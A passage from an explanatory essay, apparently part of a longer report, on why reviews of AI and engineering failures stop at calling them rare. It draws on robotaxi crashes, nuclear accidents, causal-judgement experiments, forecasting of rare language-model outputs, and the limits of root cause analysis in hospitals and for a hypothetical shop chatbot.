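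In the paper's example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

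One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often experts go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do, and studies in which hospitals got 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. They argue that allowing for error raises an extremely low estimate of risk, because practically any alternative estimate is higher. They limit the argument to small probabilities with very high stakes, since an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth analysing. The allowance also matters for a robotaxi, even though a dragged pedestrian is not a global catastrophe. In the reviewer's example, it raises the chance of a failure within 5 million miles from 4.9 to 13.6 per cent before any crash has happened.

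*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* applied this argument to the courts in 2017. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human calculation is reliable enough to support such a number.

*Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) describes a French manufacturer's claim that its new nuclear reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million years. By the rule of three, 400 reactors would need to run for 12,000 years without core damage to confirm that. Catastrophic accidents have happened orders of magnitude more often than official assessments predicted, yet governments have treated Chernobyl and Fukushima as unrepresentative "one-offs". Downer and Ramana argue that this protects the assessments from the evidence against them. They acknowledge that the exact accident rate depends on choices such as whether Fukushima counts as one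 meltdown or three.

### Choosing what to count

Statisticians call a set of events that a failure belongs to a reference class. Every event belongs to many such classes, and its frequency is different in each.

The delivery robots fall off rounded kerbs once in 50,000 deliveries. Suppose the latest fall happened on a Tuesday (one delivery in seven), on a street whose name begins with M (one in twenty), while the robot was carrying oat milk (one in fifty). If these details have nothing to do with falling, a fall matching all of them happens once in 350 million deliveries. The company could truthfully say that nothing like it had ever happened, and adding more details would make it rarer still.

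A description of the incident should include only details that affect how the system behaves. Engineers can identify them by changing one detail at a time, in a simulation or on a test track, and checking whether the robot still falls. They would keep the shape of the kerb in the description and leave out the oat milk.

Cruise did something like this in its recall notice, which says the defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. The description leaves out the hit-and-run driver, because the software could make the same mistake with someone who had tripped. Collisions that fit this description are a much better reference class than the full sequence of events on 2 October, which will probably never recur.

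A class can also be too broad. Cruise's chief executive compared the crash with the company's overall safety record, but most of the millions of uneventful miles in that record involved no situation in which the defect could have appeared.

Waymo's record in Austin shows how much the choice can matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. But Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only one of the four cities studied where Waymo's rate was higher than the human one. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25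 for human drivers. A critic and a spokesperson could each quote an accurate number for Austin and reach opposite conclusions, because the institute counted crashes serious enough to report to the police between 2021 and 2024, while Waymo counted crashes with injuries up to June 2026.

### The long tail in numbers

Even a well-chosen class can mislead if a reviewer considers it alone. Suppose there are 10,000 types of unusual road scene, and a car meets each type once per billion miles. It would then meet a scene of some type once every 100,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet any particular type about once in five years, but it would meet 40 unusual scenes a week. In the first months, almost every one would be new to the company, so it could truthfully describe nearly all of them as unprecedented.

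Most unusual scenes do not end in a crash. If the cars handled 99 per cent of them safely, the fleet would have one failure per 10 million miles, which is also the upper end of Cruise's estimate for a single defect. Retraining the software after each failure would reduce the risk slowly, because fixing one of 10,000 types of scene removes only one ten-thousandth of it. Real scenes are not equally common and nobody has a complete list of them, so these numbers only illustrate why Koopman doubts that companies can ever collect enough data to cover the tail. He argues that companies need remote staff who can help when a car meets something new, and that they should address unusual situations when they first appear, without waiting for an accident.

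### When copies fail together

The formula at the start of this section assumes that failures are independent and occur at a steady rate. Copies of one AI system can violate both assumptions. Cars that run the same software, like those in Cruise's fleet, share the same weaknesses, while weaknesses vary among human drivers.

Two fleets of 1,000 robots can have the same failure rate per robot but need very different levels of support. In the first fleet, each robot breaks down at random about once in 1,000 days, so roughly one breaks down each day, and a support team of ten could easily cope. In the second, the robots fail only when a power cut makes all 1,000 fail at once, which happens about once in 1,000 days and would overwhelm the same team. Koopman warns robotaxi companies about this risk, because a power cut, hurricane or earthquake could leave many cars needing remote help at the same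 moment.

The trigger can also become more common, as it did when a routine change at Anthropic caused its routing error to affect many more requests. A rate measured before such a change would have been accurate at the time but would not have predicted the rate afterward.

### Forecasting rare behaviour before release

A language model adds another source of chance because it can answer the same question differently each time. A developer might test a few thousand questions, see no dangerous answers, and then release the model to people who ask billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what would happen at the larger scale. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested its models.

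Their method starts from the elicitation probability of a question, which is the share of a model's possible answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour. A question that produces no harmful answer in one attempt may still produce one in every thousand. The steps are:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each test question.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
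3. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to predict the worst question among many thousands more.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, such as the highest flood in a century. Jones and colleagues generated questions meant to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 of these questions, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

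The researchers also found that the total risk can be high even when no single question is especially risky. If each of 100,000 questions has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is two and the chance of at least one is 86 per cent.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the experiments never went beyond about 1,000 times the number of test questions. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of question as the testers, although attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model. Their work still weakens the common excuse that a failure was unforeseeable because it never appeared in testing, since a developer who saw no failures in testing can still estimate how likely they are after release.

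### Failures at a known rate

A certain amount of harm is expected. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, an American physicist who worked on the quality of telephone equipment, distinguished the variation that a stable process produces all the time from variation caused by something unusual. Engineers now call the sources of the first kind common causes and the sources of the second special causes. Shewhart's control chart separates them with limits, usually set three standard deviations either side of the average, and only results outside the limits get a special investigation.

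Waymo's cars are involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. At 4 million miles a week, that is an average of 2.7 crashes a week. Chance alone would produce five or more in about one week in seven, so a manager who demanded a special explanation for each such week would mostly be investigating random variation. Eight or more in a week would fall outside Shewhart's limits and should prompt a search for a new cause, such as a faulty software update.

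Crashes within the limits still have causes, which lie in the ordinary design and operation of the service. Reducing the total number of crashes therefore requires changing the service, and a fix tailored to the latest crash will probably achieve little. By this reasoning, Cruise's defect was a common cause because it was part of the normal software in every car, even though the crash looked like a freak event.

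When a harm is one of the failures expected from a known rate, it is useful to ask who accepted that rate and why. Waymo reports an injury rate 82 per cent below its estimate for human drivers, which is a serious argument for tolerating the remaining crashes. It also says that these statistics do not establish whether its cars are safe enough, which it decides in a separate approval process before releasing software. Nobody at Cruise could have knowingly accepted a failure rate for the dragging defect, because nobody had calculated one before the crash.

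### Failures that nobody could have foreseen

Sociologists who study accidents have made the best arguments that some of them could not have been foreseen. Charles Perrow proposed the idea of the normal accident in 1984, and *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains his reasoning. Small faults are always present in a complex system, and engineers rightly regard each one as unimportant. But a nuclear power station has so many parts that billions of combinations of faults are possible, and a few of these are disastrous. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a warning light hidden behind a tag and a misleading indicator combined to cause a partial meltdown.

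Normal accidents are most likely in systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and problems spread too quickly for people to intervene. Any particular combination of faults is unlikely to occur twice, and no warning sign would have stood out beforehand from thousands of harmless faults. A company whose system fails this way can honestly call that accident unprecedented, but Perrow argues that such a system will eventually have an accident, so the company cannot say that accidents in general are unlikely.

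Downer adds the epistemic accident, which happens when engineers have good reasons for an assumption that turns out to be false. In April 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had designed the skin so that any tear would stop at a reinforcing strap. It had also tested a section of fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles, twice the planned life of the aircraft, without finding a major crack. But the test section was new, dry and properly glued, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air, and water had got into its glued joints. Tiny cracks between the rivets suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop.

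Downer argues that no test could have reproduced every combination of age, climate and manufacturing fault, so engineers could learn about some of them only from failures. Unlike normal accidents, epistemic accidents are likely to recur. In 1954 a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up from metal fatigue. Investigators could not find the cause, and a second Comet broke up the same way within four months. Such accidents are also more common in new technologies, which seem to include most AI systems, because engineers have less experience to draw on.

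Both categories are hard to apply to a particular case. American investigators blamed the Aloha accident partly on the airline's maintenance, and engineers already knew that early 737s had faulty joints that could cause cracks. Downer replies that the engineers had good evidence that cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. He is persuasive about the limits of testing, but any company can say after an accident that its assumptions were reasonable. A reviewer should ask to see what evidence for those assumptions existed before the accident.

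Cruise's crash fits neither category well. One piece of software misclassified the collision, which led directly to the dragging, so the crash did not result from many trivial faults combining. Cruise also does not appear to have had strong evidence that its software would recognise a person on the ground after an impact. Its engineers could have run the same simulations before the crash as they did afterwards, if someone had thought to request them.

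A real epistemic accident is also a poor reason to carry on as before. If nobody foresaw the failure because everyone shared a false belief about the system, every other copy of the system may be about to fail in the same way.

### What a sound frequency can settle

A company needs a reliable rate to decide whether to keep a fleet running while it investigates. Cruise made that decision the day after the crash. Its engineers needed three weeks to study the defect, which equated to roughly 750,000 miles of driving. Cruise's eventual estimate implied a 1 to 7 per cent chance of another such collision in that time.

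But Cruise did not have this estimate on 3 October. It had one collision in about 5 million miles, and the highest rate compatible with that record was one per 900,000 miles. At that rate, the chance of another collision within three weeks was more than half. Pausing the fleet until engineers had narrowed the range of possible rates would have been safer, even though their later figures suggest that continuing was less dangerous than it could have been.

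Cruise could have made a reasonable case for resuming operations once it had the figures. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of streets where its cars operate. Cruise's defect would add between 0.01 and 0.1 collisions with a risk of serious injury per million miles. If its cars were much safer than human drivers in every other respect, taking them off the road could have led to more injuries overall, provided that people drove themselves instead.

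That argument holds only while the defect is hard to remove. By 2 November, one month after the crash, Cruise had written a software update and installed it on its supervised test cars. Once a fix existed, even a rate of one per 100 million miles was no reason to run the old software.

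## Why do reviews stop at "rare"?

A failure's frequency does not reveal its cause, so a reviewer who ends with "this was rare" has stopped too early. Researchers have studied why people in other fields accept an unusual circumstance as an explanation. Some of the reasons these researchers give involve self-interest, but others would apply even to a reviewer with nothing to lose.

### People choose the unusual event as the cause

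A forest fire needs oxygen and dry wood as well as a dropped match, yet most people would say that the match caused it. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that people pick out a cause by imagining how events could have gone more normally. Few people imagine a forest without oxygen, because oxygen is always there. Hitchcock and Knobe use "normal" to mean both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen.

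They describe an experiment about a university receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors aren't, but both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down a message. Both people contributed to the shortage. But on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), participants' average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

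Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, tested rarity rather than a broken rule. They recruited 480 people online, and each read one version of one of four short stories in which two events preceded an outcome. The outcome needed both events in some versions and only one of them in others. The researchers also varied whether a particular event was common or unlikely. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that this event had caused the outcome. The averages below exclude 110 people who answered questions about the story incorrectly.

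| | Event was common | Event was rare |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome needed both events | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Either event was enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

A rare event seemed more like the cause when the outcome required both it and another event, and less like the cause when either event alone was enough. The delivery robot's fall is an example of the first case, because it required both a rounded kerb and software that could not recognise one.

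Icard and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula. If an outcome needs both event C and event A, the strength with which people regard C as the cause is:

1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A)

P(C) and P(A) are the probabilities of events C and A. The idea is that people imagine alternatives in proportion to how likely they are. The outcome disappears when they imagine C not happening, so C seems decisive. When they imagine C happening, it produces the outcome only if A happens too.

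Company A's robots encounter a rounded kerb on one delivery in 50,000, and their software has the defect on every delivery. The formula gives the kerb a strength of 1, the maximum, and the defect a strength of 1/50,000. People who judged by frequency alone would therefore blame the kerb almost entirely. But the defect also breaks a norm, because software ought to recognise kerbs, and the pen experiment suggests that people would blame the defect more if they noticed this. A reviewer may notice the broken norm more easily if somebody wrote down beforehand what the software was supposed to do.

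Hitchcock and Knobe defend choosing abnormal causes because these are often the best things to change. A student who fails a test after a night of drinking should think about drinking less, not about weaker gravity. But a rare event can be a poor thing to change. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a Mr Jones leaves work early and dies when a drugged teenager drives through a red light. Participants asked to complete his family's sentence "if only…" tended to wish that he had left at his regular time. That would have saved him but would not reduce drugged driving.

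Knobe and Icard later helped test two more predictions of the formula on 1,008 people, and the results supported both. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, warn that earlier research often neglected what the people in the stories knew. The participants in Icard and colleagues' experiment also spent only a minute or two on the task, while an incident reviewer may have weeks and a lot of data. These experiments are therefore good evidence about what a reviewer will think at first, but weak evidence about what they will conclude in the final report.

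The choice of cause also affects what readers infer. *Learning from explanations* describes an experiment in which people who knew how causes combined to produce an event could infer from an explanation whether the cause it named was normal. So if a company mentions only the kerb, readers may conclude that the kerb was unusual, even though the company never said so.

### Investigators stop at a cause they recognise

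Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator working backwards from an accident never reaches a natural end. In 1990 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that investigators rely on stop rules, often unstated. They stop when their information runs out, when they reach an unusual but familiar kind of event that seems to explain the accident, or when they find a cause they know how to correct.

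The first two rules can easily lead an investigator to blame rarity. A robot's logs may not show why its software misjudged a kerb, and the kerb plainly looks odd. Under the third rule, she would continue, because nobody can fix rarity. She might then stop at the missing training images, which the company can collect, before finding out why the company began operating in a new district without checking the kerbs there.

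Rasmussen's argument was mainly theoretical, but later interviews support part of it. In 2010 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel reported on interviews with 22 accident investigators in Sweden. They found that many investigations stopped at causes that already had a remedy available. They attributed this and other departures from the ideal mostly to investigators' working conditions, and less to faulty reasoning.

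The same three researchers had examined eight investigation manuals in 2009. All eight were based on a model in which accidents result from chains of causes and weaknesses in defences, and they directed investigators towards the kinds of factor in that model. The researchers summarised the result as "what you look for is what you find". This is plausible, but they studied the manuals and did not compare what different investigators found in the same accident. An AI company could create the same problem with a report form that has a field for the unusual input that triggered a failure but none for the decisions that left the system unprepared for it.

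### Organisations discount warnings

A failure can also look rare because an organisation has ignored earlier ones. In 2006 the safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods described a chemical fire at a factory whose owner had already had a similar one at a plant abroad. Workers knew about the earlier fire but thought it irrelevant because the foreign plant's people and working practices seemed different from their own. Cook and Woods called this "distancing through differencing". If every site dismisses the others' accidents this way, the same failure can seem new at each of them.

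Cook and Woods relied on a single case, and differences between sites are sometimes important. A company whose robots have no wheels has little reason to worry about rounded kerbs. A difference matters if it would have prevented the failure, but workers who have already decided that an accident is irrelevant are unlikely to ask whether it would have.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found another way that warnings come to be discounted when she studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed seven astronauts. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for. But the shuttle had returned safely, and their analysis suggested that the joint could tolerate some erosion. They reached similar conclusions as more damage appeared on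 later flights. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that most of the people involved were following accepted procedures rather than knowingly breaking rules.

Once engineers classify damage as acceptable, they stop counting it as failure, so the eventual accident looks like the first failure. Vaughan's 1996 book gives detailed evidence about one organisation. It mainly explains decisions made before an accident and does not show how often reviewers afterwards overlook what their colleagues had come to accept.

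The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested a related idea in experiments published in 2008. Participants, including NASA staff, read about the manager of an unmanned space mission, who made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story. They rated him about as highly when the mission escaped disaster by luck as when it simply succeeded, and lower when it failed. In another experiment, participants were more willing to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather if they knew that earlier missions had survived similar conditions.

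Near misses do not always have this effect. In later experiments, people became more cautious when the description of a near miss emphasised how close it had come to disaster. The wording of an AI company's logs could therefore affect what gets investigated. An engineer is more likely to investigate "vehicle stopped a hand's width from a child" than "vehicle recovered", even though both could describe the same event.

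### Two kinds of surprise

In the 1980s the Israeli researcher Zvi Lanir distinguished situational surprise, when something unexpected happens but people's basic beliefs survive, from fundamental surprise, when an event shows those beliefs to be wrong. He illustrated the difference with a probably invented story about the dictionary author Noah Webster, whose wife came home to find him embracing the maid. She said she was surprised, and he replied that he was surprised and she was astonished. Her surprise was fundamental because she had to reconsider her marriage, whereas Webster had only misjudged when she would return.

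Lanir was writing about Israel's failure to anticipate the war of October 1973. Better information about the date of an attack can prevent a situational surprise, but it does not help people who believe no attack is possible. He argued that organisations tend to treat a fundamental surprise as a situational one, because they can then correct a detail and keep their beliefs.

Calling a failure rare can do this. If the robot company believes its training images cover the city's streets, the fall should make it doubt how it chooses those images. But the company can instead decide it was unlucky with one kerb, add a few pictures and keep its method. Epistemic accidents, which come from well-supported assumptions that turn out to be false, are particularly likely to cause fundamental surprise.

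Lanir's distinction is hard to apply because it depends on whose beliefs the reviewer considers. Cruise's staff and Koopman, for example, disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen the dragging. A reviewer needs to record what the organisation believed before the event, preferably from documents written at the time.

### How nuclear risk estimates survived Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three reactor meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A widely cited estimate had been one severe accident per reactor every 100,000 years. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, asks why such estimates remained credible afterwards. He accepts that one contrary result need not disprove a theory, since someone who finds water boiling at 98 degrees should suspect the thermometer. But he thinks experts, officials and journalists defended these estimates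 too readily, using four kinds of argument that each contain some truth.

The interpretive defence denies that the estimate failed. Engineers design a plant to withstand a specified set of conditions, called its design basis, and the tsunami exceeded Fukushima's. By one account, the wave was about 49 feet high and the backup generators stood 33 feet above sea level. The American Nuclear Society suggested that the plant's performance could be called a "success", given that its designers had not considered a disaster on that scale. Downer replies that choosing the right design basis is part of assessing risk, so a wave that exceeds it shows that the assessment was wrong. Downer's *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (2014) also notes that geologists already knew of a similar tsunami in 869 and had data suggesting that one came about every thousand years.

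People who use the relevance defence admit that one assessment failed but insist that others are different. After Fukushima they pointed to the plant's old design and Japan's weak regulation. Western officials had similarly called Chernobyl "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident". Both responses are distancing through differencing, applied to whole countries. Downer answers that Fukushima's reactors were an American design still used at 23 American plants, and that regulators had repeatedly reassessed the design by newer standards and declared it safe.

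People who use the compliance defence say that the calculation was sound but people broke the rules. TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima, had indeed concealed safety breaches for years. Downer argues that an assessor who assumes perfect behaviour has made a mistake, just as if they had miscalculated the frequency of earthquakes, because people break rules in every organisation and no rulebook covers every situation. The mistake matters most when the claimed risk is very low. If misconduct alone caused a meltdown once in 10,000 years, the true rate would be 11 times an estimate of once in 100,000 years that ignored misconduct.

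The last argument, the redemption defence, is that experts made an error but have since corrected it. After Fukushima, for example, regulators around the world reviewed their plants and announced improvements. Downer agrees that such reviews improve assessments, but nobody can tell by how much, because correcting a known error does not reveal how many unknown errors remain, and the next accident may have nothing to do with tsunamis.

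*Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (Collins, 2022), a post on a personal blog, defends the nuclear industry, where Collins spent his career. He objects that all engineers investigate failures and correct their causes, and that Downer unfairly treats this as making excuses. The United States has recorded 1,645 dam failures since 1848, yet people keep building dams and nobody accuses their designers of disowning the past. Collins also blames the public for demanding absolute assurances that no honest engineer could give.

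But he concedes much of Downer's case. He calls the argument about design basis "just semantics", because the assessment was still at fault for leaving out the conditions that destroyed the plant. He calculates that meltdowns have happened more than once per 10,000 reactor-years, over a hundred times the rate claimed for new designs. He also agrees that nobody can calculate a risk as low as one in a million per year, since nobody can list every way a reactor might fail.

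Collins is right that an organisation should find and correct the fault, and Downer is right that the correction does not restore confidence in the old estimate. An AI company can act on both points by correcting its software and raising its estimate of the risk from faults it has not found.

### Were the hazards already known?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that major disasters only look like freak accidents. They say people knew about the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures stopped organisations from acting. Before the Challenger launch, for example, several engineers warned repeatedly about the effect of cold weather on the rocket seals. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's bonds, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model.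 About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and customers withdrew so much money that it collapsed.

Kroll and colleagues see the same pressures in AI companies, including a rush to release products and a reluctance to hear bad news. But one of their AI examples fits their argument poorly, because the people responsible do not seem to have known about the hazard, although it was discoverable. An American healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because less money was spent on them for equivalent conditions. The developers had worried about bias in general but had not realised that their measure of illness would cause it.

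The paper relies on selected cases, so it cannot show how often apparently freak accidents had known hazards. Famous disasters attract long inquiries, which are likely to find a warning somewhere, and hindsight bias makes that warning look clearer than it was. A fairer test would also count the warnings about accidents that never happened. "Known" is also ambiguous, because one engineer may have described a hazard in a memo that never reached anyone who could act on it. Even so, the examples give reviewers a good reason to search for earlier warnings before they call a failure unforeseeable.

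### What the law rewards

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, people who sue for negligence generally must show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm they suffered. So a company that calls an accident unforeseeable is also making part of its legal defence.

The defence is narrower than the phrase suggests. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left unattended, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company might have to foresee that its cars could injure someone lying in the road, but not exactly how the person came to be there.

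Courts take rarity into account. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside a cricket ground. Batsmen had hit balls into the road about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords decided that the risk was foreseeable but small enough for the club to ignore. *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), a case about oil leaking from a ship in Sydney Harbour, limited this principle. The judges held that a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk if it was easy to remove.

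These rules give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer a report that emphasises surprise and contains little about missed precautions. American federal courts do not let claimants use later repairs to prove negligence, but many do not extend this protection to the investigation report. The law also creates an opposite incentive, because a company that has had one accident will find it harder to call the next one unforeseeable. How much either incentive changes what AI companies write is unknown.

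### What average scores leave out

Machine-learning engineers usually hold back a random part of their data, test the system on it and report an average score. Kroll and colleagues named their paper after one such score, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient with a disease, above a randomly chosen negative one.

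Such a test, like Google's samples of typical queries, can miss or barely register a failure that happens every time an unusual situation occurs. If Company A tested its robots on 10,000 randomly chosen deliveries, there would be an 82 per cent chance that no delivery involved a rounded kerb. Even in a perfectly representative test, failures at rounded kerbs would lower the robots' measured success rate by only 0.002 percentage points.

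When the system later meets such a kerb, engineers may call it out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the system learned from. The phrase can help them decide what data to collect, but like "beyond design basis", it describes where their preparation ended without explaining why they stopped there.

The missing data may also concern something common, as with Koopman's road workers in yellow vests. Kroll and colleagues mention *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which three major systems for analysing faces performed far worse on women of colour, who are not edge cases in human society. Machine-learning researchers know about this problem and often report results for separate groups, but such tests reveal poor performance only on groups that somebody thought to define.

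### Excuse or honest mistake?

Blaming a failure on rarity is a deliberate excuse only if the person doing so knows, or at least suspects, that rarity does not explain it. Documents can sometimes prove that knowledge or suspicion. Soon after Fukushima, a British civil servant wrote in an internal email that officials needed to present the events as part of the safety processes of a 1960s reactor. The email shows that the writer wanted to reassure the public before anyone could have fully understood the accident, although the writer may have believed the message.

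Downer warns against assuming deception, since people don't always make such arguments deliberately and even critics of the nuclear industry repeat them. The experiments support him, because Icard and colleagues' participants had nothing to gain from choosing the rare event, and Dillon and Tinsley's had no reputation to protect when they praised a lucky manager. Self-interest and honest error can also combine. An engineer may sincerely believe that a strange kerb explains a fall, and a lawyer may choose the engineer's account over a colleague's because it is the safest one to publish.

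None of these explanations has direct support from reviews of AI incidents. The experiments used invented stories, Lundberg and his colleagues studied investigations in other industries, and Vaughan and Downer wrote about spacecraft and nuclear power. Kroll and colleagues discuss AI, but mainly by comparing it with earlier disasters. Researchers could test the explanations by giving engineers incident files that differ only in how unusual the circumstances appear. If the engineers asked for fewer software tests when the circumstances looked more unusual, that would be evidence of an error in judgement. Researchers could also tell half of the engineers that the company's lawyers would read their reports, to see whether fear of liability made the error worse.

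## What do root cause analysis and the Swiss cheese model find?

Organisations that want to know more about a failure than how rare it was often use root cause analysis, a range of methods for working back from an incident to causes that somebody can remove. Most American hospitals use it after serious incidents, and much of the research on how well it works comes from health care. The Swiss cheese model, a picture of how an accident gets past several safeguards, is just as well known, but some critics think it encourages people to blame bad luck.

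### The five whys

The simplest kind of root cause analysis is the five whys, which Toyota made famous. An investigator asks why a failure happened, then asks why about each answer until she has about five answers. She treats the last one as the root cause.

Suppose an online furniture shop uses a chatbot that searches the shop's help pages and writes replies with a language model. A customer asks if she can return a mattress she has slept on. The chatbot promises a full refund within 90 days, but the shop takes back only unopened mattresses, so it refuses to refund her. Asha, an engineer, and Ben, who manages customer service, each investigate.

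| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the chatbot make a false promise? | The model had no policy to work from | No employee read the reply before it went out |
| Why? | The search found no page about mattresses | Managers had stopped requiring approval for replies about refunds |
| Why? | The help pages now called them "sleep products" | Customers were waiting two days for approved replies |
| Why? | The marketing team had renamed the product categories without telling the engineers | Only two people were approving replies |
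| Why? | Anyone could edit the help pages without a review | The shop had cut its support team when it bought the chatbot |
| Fix | Make engineers review changes to the help pages | Hire more staff and restore approval |

Both chains are true and both analysts are honest, but they reach different root causes because the false promise had several causes and they had to choose one at each "why". Asha relied on the software logs, and Ben relied on the growing queue he had watched. Ben could also have asked a sixth question and found that the chatbot's supplier had promised to halve his team's work. A colleague in the press office, using a different stop rule, might have stopped at once because few customers ask about mattresses they have slept on.

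Asha's fix would keep the search working, but the chatbot could still invent a policy on any subject that the help pages leave out. Ben's would catch many invented policies but slow down every reply. Neither suggested the simpler change of making the chatbot pass a question to a person whenever its search finds nothing. That change belongs near the top of Asha's chain, but the five whys leads investigators to focus on the bottom.

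Real AI incidents seem to have several causes too. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) labelled 41 incidents from the AI Incident Database with an average of 3.78 technical causes each. The average is rough because they worked from public reports and marked about half of all their labels as "potential". It also leaves out organisational causes such as Ben's staff cuts.

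Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers the choice of a root cause arbitrary. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, she uses the phrase "root cause seduction" for people's wish to name one cause because doing so gives them an illusion of control. She discusses the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which faulty software played a part. Boeing's chief executive said that accidents always involve a chain of events and that the company could break this chain by changing the software. Leveson asks why the software had no backup for a critical sensor, how competition with Airbus affected Boeing's managers, and whether the regulator had enough resources. She admits that she was speculating, since the accident reports were not yet available, but her questions show how much a company can leave unexamined when it focuses on the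 cause it already knows how to fix.

### What hospital investigations recommend

At a large hospital, a surgeon put the wrong lens in a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the room and that a double check had failed. The hospital introduced a training programme, better documentation, a poster about double checks and a protocol that made the surgeon personally responsible for selecting the lens. A year later, another patient at the hospital received the wrong lens, this time selected by the surgeon.

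*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to introduce eight problems with the way hospitals investigate incidents. One is that a team may stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out anything the organisation thinks it cannot change. Another is that hospitals usually analyse one incident at a time, so they may work hard to prevent a very rare event while neglecting the conditions that allowed it. Hospitals also depend on equipment suppliers they do not control. The furniture shop would have the same problem if it rented its chatbot from an AI company.

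Peerally and colleagues' commentary did not count how often these problems occur. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 investigations carried out at one American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. The hospital's teams proposed solutions in only 106 of them. Of the 499 solutions, 20 per cent were training, 19.6 per cent were changes to a process, and 15.2 per cent were reminders of an existing policy. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team wrote that the hospital's "counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence". The team blamed human error and recommended emphasising the policy again at staff meetings.

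That team treated a lapse as a one-off, much as a company might treat a strange kerb or an odd question. But Kellogg and colleagues list 25 cases of objects left inside patients during the eight years, each investigated separately. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so there were about three cases a year, or one in every 11,000 operations. That gave the hospital enough cases to study together. The separate investigations may still have been useful, because there might have been more cases without them.

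Other researchers have graded recommendations by how much they rely on people behaving differently. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded 760 recommendations from 214 investigations at Hong Kong's public hospitals. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) graded recommendations from 300 Australian investigations from 2022 and 2023, 39 per cent of which used root cause analysis. The examples in the table apply the grades to the shop's chatbot.

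| Grade | What the fix relies on | Example for the chatbot | Hong Kong | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | A change to the system itself | The software can state refund terms only by copying them from the policy | 2% | 6% |
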